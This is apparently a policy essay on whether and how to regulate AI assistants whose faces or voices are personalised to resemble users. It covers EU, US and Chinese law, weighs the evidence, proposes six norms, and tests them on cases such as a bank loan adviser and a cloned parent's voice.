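Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. Hiding a trace of the user's face in the AI's face looks like a manipulative technique, because users can't tell why the face appeals to them. The three conditions are harder to meet. Serious financial loss counts as harm under the Act's preamble, even if the company didn't intend it. But a regulator would still have to show that the face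 changed people's decisions, and in the Düsseldorf experiment researchers detected no effect of resemblance.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the disclosure requirements in Article 50. Providers must design an assistant so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, an exception the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes as limited in scope. Businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must label them. Both disclosures must reach people by their first interaction with the system.

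The Commission's summary page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, lists helping people to "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI" as one aim of these duties. The duties do little towards that aim for appearance, because users who know that an avatar is software still don't know that its face includes some of their own features. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. An avatar that looks like a celebrity can fit this definition, but a stranger's face with 40% of the user's features probably doesn't, since nobody would mistake it for a picture of the user.

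Under the EU AI Act, businesses must generally tell people when they use biometric data to sort them into categories such as age or sex, and Article 5 bans using such data to infer an individual's race. A product that inferred each customer's race from a photograph and supplied a matching avatar could therefore break the law, while one that only copied a facial feature, such as the shape of the customer's nose, might not.

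Privacy laws such as the GDPR apply to the photographs used to personalise an avatar. A company needs a legal basis for using someone's photograph and must state the purpose. A bank that collected photographs to check identities couldn't freely reuse them to make its sales avatar more appealing. The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data, usually requiring explicit consent, but they apply only when a company processes the data to identify someone uniquely. Making an avatar that resembles a customer doesn't identify anyone, so a company could argue that the ordinary rules apply and that a line in its privacy policy is enough.

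Illinois law doesn't depend on identification in this way. Before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry, it must state the specific purpose and get a written release, which can be electronic. Marking landmarks on a customer's photograph to morph it would probably count as such a scan. But neither the Illinois law nor the GDPR's biometric rules would cover a lookalike that software arrived at from sales data alone, without processing a face or voice.

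California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't regulate who the chatbot looks or sounds like, and it exempts bots used only for customer service. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University argues that California and New York let users decide what form an artificial relationship takes and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design.

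China's rules on humanlike AI services prohibit emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, and require a safety assessment before launch. However, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover only services that simulate a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering and work assistants are excluded unless they also do this. The rules would therefore not protect somewho asks an avatar about a loan twice a year, even if the avatar's face made it more persuasive.

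The guidelines from China's Supreme People's Court have no such restriction. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), people may not use AI to create or distribute recognisable digital replicas of others, including cloned faces and voices, without their consent. This protects a singer whose voice a company copies, but gives less protection to a user whose features a company has blended into a stranger's face so that nobody will recognise them.

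A separate Chinese draft on "digital virtual humans" would fill part of this gap. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* reports that companies would need separate consent before using sensitive personal information for modelling or image generation, and would have to delete personal information if someone withdrew consent. According to Mondaq, the draft also prohibits using digital humans to promote products falsely or improperly induce people to buy. The measures were still in draft in August 2026.

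### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU proposal, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, comes closest to addressing the problem, but the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. A regulator could argue that secretly giving a sales avatar some of a customer's own features is likely to manipulate that customer, without having to prove that it caused anyone significant harm.

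The proposal also contains a blacklist of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. The Commission could add to it later without a new law, and hidden resemblance could be one of the additions. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, so they could not affect any product before late 2027.

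The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 of the proposal covers only minors and certain sensitive data. If an advertisement addressed lonely users in a tender voice without drawing on such data, the proposal would prohibit it only if it fell under the general ban in Article 10.

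Peters (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects that the proposal overlaps with existing rules. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. Four academics, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), say in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that whether it protects consumers well from AI agents still needs careful study.

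### The case for limits

The argument for limiting personalised appearance has four premises:

1. The appearance carries no information about the assistant's reliability.
2. It changes what users decide.
3. Users can't easily notice this influence or correct for it.
4. The company gains when they don't.

If all four are true, neither the user nor the company is likely to fix the problem, and someone else has to.

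An assistant's resemblance to the user almost certainly gives no information about whether its answers are accurate. Another person's likeness can give such information if that person has checked the assistant's answers and licensed their face as a kind of signature. There is never such an agreement when the user's own face is secretly blended into the assistant's.

Evidence that resemblance changes decisions is much weaker. In one game, people trusted clones of their own voices a little more, and experiments on faces have had conflicting results. No published experiment has tested whether people accept more wrong advice from an avatar that looks like them.

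Supporters of limits can reply that the effects that matter may be too small to detect in a laboratory. Suppose 20,000 of a bank's customers are wrongly advised each month to choose a more expensive loan, and a lookalike face raises acceptance from 40% to 40.5%. Almost no experiment would detect this difference, yet 100 more customers a month would choose that loan. The reply is correct, but it applies equally to other design choices, such as the colour of a button, so it can't justify a limit without the other premises.

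The evidence on whether people notice personalisation favours limits. Hardly anyone in Düsseldorf recognised their own features, and people trusted their own cloned voice more even after being warned that the other party was untrustworthy. But users who learn when their assistant was wrong may need less protection, because people rely less on a partner's face once they know the partner's record. Xinhua reports that Zhou Jiahai, a senior official at China's top court, favoured legal protection when presenting the court's guidelines, saying, "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception."

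Whether the company gains depends on how it earns money. A lender profits when a customer accepts an expensive loan, while a company that sells subscriptions to an assistant may lose customers who discover that the assistant's advice was bad. There is no documented case of an assistant secretly using its user's face, and these incentives alone don't prove that any company has acted on them.

A limit could also depend on the designer's intent. Kuch and colleagues, who studied cloned voices of familiar people, use a definition of a "dark pattern" with three conditions: the designer intends to persuade, the resulting action serves the persuader and not the user, and the method is deceptive and covert. A lookalike that emerges from sales data doesn't clearly meet the first condition, because nobody planned the resemblance. A limit that required proof of intent would therefore not protect its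 users, even though they are in the same position as if someone had planned it.

The best reason for limiting covert resemblance may be that users would lose little. Nobody has asked for a banking avatar with their own face secretly blended into it. When a practice offers users almost no benefit, a modest chance of harm is enough to justify a rule against it, provided the rule is easy to enforce. This reasoning doesn't extend to faces and voices that users want.

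### The case against limits

Opponents of limits can first argue that the evidence for them is weak. Besides the Düsseldorf result, sharing a job interviewer's race had no detectable effect on trust, and Kuch and colleagues write that their findings moderate common concerns about manipulation by cloned voices. Regulators also have limited staff, who could work instead on practices that demonstrably cost people money, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Supporters can reply that these experiments were mostly small and short, and that companies can run far larger ones in private. But a legislator who imposes limits for this reason is acting on a suspicion and should choose a narrow rule.

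Zamir, the legal scholar who reviewed the voice-clone experiment for Jotwell, takes a position between the two camps. Zamir accepts that the clone increased trust but finds it less worrying than other online manipulation, and doesn't see enough reason to ban it. Zamir still thinks users have a right to know that a bot is imitating their voice, even if knowing doesn't change what they do. Disclosure might also put them on guard, because it reveals that the company is willing to manipulate them.

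Zamir also thinks that duties to disclose are generally ineffective, and takes the experiment as further evidence of this, because telling people about the AI did not reduce their trust in the clone. This is consistent with supporting a right to know, since that right doesn't depend on its effects. A patient, for example, has a right to see a diagnosis even if it won't change the treatment. If a test found that a notice about the imitation did not change how much people relied on the AI, this would be evidence against the notice as a safeguard, but Zamir would still want companies to give it. Someone who cares only about preventing bad loans would want a stronger safeguard.

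Another objection is that every avatar has to look like something, and a face picked by a designer or by lottery might be just as persuasive as one chosen because people trust it. This makes a ban on persuasive faces unworkable, but a ban on certain ways of choosing them could still work, since a company can avoid feeding users' photographs into its software whatever face it ends up with. Opponents could answer that such a ban rewards companies for never measuring the effects of their avatars, because they would then have no incriminating records. That is a real weakness, and the main remedy is to make companies test their avatars where mistakes are serious.

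One argument against limits is that some users want a familiar face or voice. People are free to choose human advisers partly because they like them or share a home town with them, and companies can offer users the same freedom. A user who asks for a grandmother's voice knows better than any regulator what it means to them. But wanting to hear a voice is different from wanting it to influence a decision about a mortgage, and users who agree to the voice might never think about its influence. The evidence on realistic doubles also suggests that few people would enjoy an avatar with their own face, so a company that offered one only on request would probably get few requests.

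Comfort may matter most in health and education. A frightened patient might describe symptoms more fully to a kind voice, and a pupil might ask it a question they would be ashamed to ask a teacher. If so, a limit that made assistants colder would harm the people it was meant to protect. There is little evidence for or against this, and participants in the peer-support study disagreed about whether a face was comforting.

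Kuch and colleagues doubt that familiar voices would help in these settings. They point out that a mismatch between voice and body can unsettle people, and that patients and pupils may find it harder than others to tell a simulation from reality. They tested no patients, so this is an argument rather than a finding. They also mention giving people who have lost their speech a synthetic voice they identify with, which any limit should still allow.

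Designers can also partly separate comfort from persuasion. An assistant could keep its kind voice while it asks about symptoms, then show its recommendation and reasons in writing before the patient decides. Nobody has tested whether this preserves the comfort and reduces any overreliance, but it would be easy to try.

### Six possible norms

The following norms are more specific than a general rule that avatars must not exploit users, which would leave companies unsure how to comply. A regulator, a professional body or a company could adopt any of the norms separately.

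| Norm | What it prevents | What it costs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No covert resemblance | Hiding a user's own features in an avatar | Almost nothing for users | Swap photographs between matched accounts; inspect the data that the selection software uses |
| Resemblance only at the user's request | Lookalikes switched on by default or permitted deep in the terms | Some users who would enjoy one never find the setting | Accept every default and compare faces; inspect the log of requests |
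| Disclosure of the imitation itself | Users not knowing whose face or voice they are responding to | One more notice, which may make a harmless voice feel creepy | Read the notice; ask users afterwards what it told them |
| No tuning of appearance to raise sales or compliance | Choosing faces because people obey them | Companies lose a cheap way to increase revenue | Inspect the software's goal and the results for rejected faces |
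| Consent from anyone imitated | Borrowing a person's identity, and the trust they have earned | Licence fees; some voices become unavailable | Ask for a dated record of consent and test whether withdrawal works |
| Testing before high-stakes use | Releasing an avatar that raises acceptance of wrong advice | Time, participants and repeated tests after updates | Compare the published plan with the results |

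A norm against covert resemblance should forbid companies from using a person's photograph, recording or embedding to choose or generate the avatar unless that person has asked for it. This rule is simpler than a maximum similarity score, and both auditors and engineers can understand it. The norm should not set such a score, because if a product offers 1,000 faces, some will resemble any given user by chance, and different face-recognition models would identify different ones.

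Such a rule leaves a gap, because software can learn which features each user responds to from clicks and purchases, without a photograph. Only the norm against tuning would prevent this. That norm is the hardest to enforce from outside, because the evidence is in the company's records. It is also the hardest to define, because a company could switch from tuning for sales to tuning for "satisfaction" or time spent in the app, and might end up with the same face.

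A better version would specify what companies may tune for. Take the bank's assistant from the previous section, which is right 75% of the time. Customers accept 70% of its recommendations from the neutral face and 76% from the deployed one, so a company that maximised acceptance would choose the deployed face. They make the right choice equally often with either face, so a company that maximised correct decisions would have no reason to prefer it. And if the company counted accepting wrong advice as twice as bad as accepting right advice is good, it could use this score:

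score = a · R − 2 · (1 − a) · W

As before, a is the share of recommendations that are right, and R and W are the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. The neutral face scores 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and the deployed face 0.63 − 0.26 = 0.37, so the company would keep the neutral face. The drawback is that the company has to know which recommendations were right. It can work this out for loans, but usually not for career advice.

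The company should ask users separately whether they want a lookalike adviser, and make "no" as easy to choose as "yes". Uploading a photograph to make a holiday card isn't a request for one, and neither is accepting the terms of service. Without a separate question, users would soon be making the request by ticking a box without reading it.

The wording of a disclosure matters for the same reason. "We made this voice from a recording of you" is better than "You are talking to an AI" because it identifies whose features the system is using. Users should see the disclosure when the conversation starts and again before a decision that is hard to reverse. A notice may inform people without protecting them, so it is a poor substitute for the other norms. It is most useful when users have requested the personalised appearance themselves and the remaining worry is that they will forget.

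Consent is only useful if people can change their minds. Kuch and colleagues want voice owners to be able to track, update and withdraw their consent, and want someone to monitor cloning platforms. Withdrawal has to remove the embedding and the finished voice as well as the original recording, or the assistant will keep speaking in that person's voice.

Testing costs less than companies might claim. The equivalence test in the previous section needed about 1,650 people per face for wrong advice. Testing right advice as well doubles that number, so comparing two faces takes about 6,600 people. Paying each person £2.50, as in the used-car experiment, would cost £16,500 before bonuses and staff time. A bank can easily afford that, but a charity with a small advice service might not be able to. In *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (陈, 2026), the law professor Chen Bing proposes licensing and full audits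 for digital humans in medical diagnosis and financial transactions, with lighter supervision for entertainment and basic customer service. Dividing uses by risk in this way would concentrate the cost where wrong advice does the most damage.

### A bank adviser with a trace of the customer's face

Suppose a bank blends 30% of each customer's identity photograph into the face of its loan adviser and tells nobody. This breaks the norms on covert resemblance, requests and disclosure. It probably also breaks the norm on tuning, because it is hard to think of another reason for blending the faces. If the bank believes that a familiar-looking face helps customers accept good advice, it can describe the feature openly and let customers ask for it.

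The law is less clear than the ethics. In the EU, the bank would probably breach the GDPR by reusing the photographs without telling customers. It would breach the AI Act's ban on manipulation only if the face distorted decisions enough to make significant harm likely. Illinois's biometric law exempts financial institutions covered by federal bank privacy rules, although a separate company that made the avatars might still be liable. In China, the rules on humanlike AI would usually not apply to a loan adviser, because it would count as customer service.

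A ban on this practice seems justified even though the effect may be tiny or absent. Customers would lose nothing from a ban, matched accounts can reveal a breach, and the few customers whom the face influences could pay for that influence over ten years. Zamir would presumably only require the bank to disclose the imitation. A disclosure rule may have much the same effect as a ban in practice, because a bank that had to announce "this face contains part of yours" would be unlikely to go ahead.

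### A late parent's voice

A woman has kept her father's voice messages since his death and asks a company to give her assistant his voice. She knows it is a clone, and she chose it. The norms on covert resemblance and disclosure don't rule this out, and the company isn't tuning anything. Kuch and colleagues discourage using familiar voices by default or without explicit consent, but they can imagine letting users choose a particular voice for a robot they own if there were better rules on consent.

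The difficulty is consent, because leaving messages for his daughter doesn't mean that her father agreed to let an assistant imitate him. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of the dead, although EU countries can make their own rules. China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents take legal action over misuse of the person's likeness, so the daughter's brother might object. If the father left instructions, the company should follow them. If he left none, the agreement of his closest relatives is probably the best substitute, at least for private use. Refusing every such request would deny the daughter what she wants, even though her father may not have minded.

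The larger risk comes from how the voice is used. Talking about the garden is unlikely to harm anyone, but if the voice recommends selling the house, the daughter may hear a language model's advice as her parent's judgment. No experiment shows how strong this effect is. Kuch and colleagues note that their results, from a lecturer and two content creators, may not apply to family members.

One compromise is to allow her father's voice for conversation but switch to an ordinary voice, or to text, for recommendations about money or health. She might find the switch painful, and some users would rather give up the feature than hear their father interrupted. But it would keep her trust in his voice from influencing decisions he knew nothing about. The company should also never use his voice to sell her anything. A stricter rule makes sense for children, and China already prohibits humanlike AI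 services from offering minors virtual family members.

### A health assistant with a warm default voice

A health service might give every patient the same warm voice because people in a pilot found it reassuring. This voice imitates nobody, except perhaps an actor who was paid for the recordings. The norms on resemblance therefore don't apply, and choosing a default that suits most people is an ordinary design decision.

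The norm against tuning for compliance is awkward in this case because doctors want patients to follow good advice, and a voice that persuades more patients to take their tablets helps them. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 recommendations, 95% of them right, and the warm voice raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 88% and of wrong advice from 40% to 52%. Patients then accept 760 more good recommendations and 60 more bad ones. The warm voice does more good than harm unless accepting a bad recommendation hurts a patient, on average, about 13 times as much as accepting a good one helps.

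The harm is probably well below that level for reminders about tablets, but it could be far above it for chest pain, because a patient who accepts false reassurance may die, while many of those who accept good advice would have sought help anyway. The service should therefore test the voice separately for each kind of advice. It might keep the voice for routine questions and use a plainer voice or a written warning for emergencies.

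Patients should also be able to change the voice, because listeners disagree widely about which voices they like, and a voice that sounds warm to one patient can sound condescending to another. The service should keep a record of why it chose the default. If it later switches to a voice whose advice patients follow more often, the record will show whether anyone first checked what happened when the advice was wrong.
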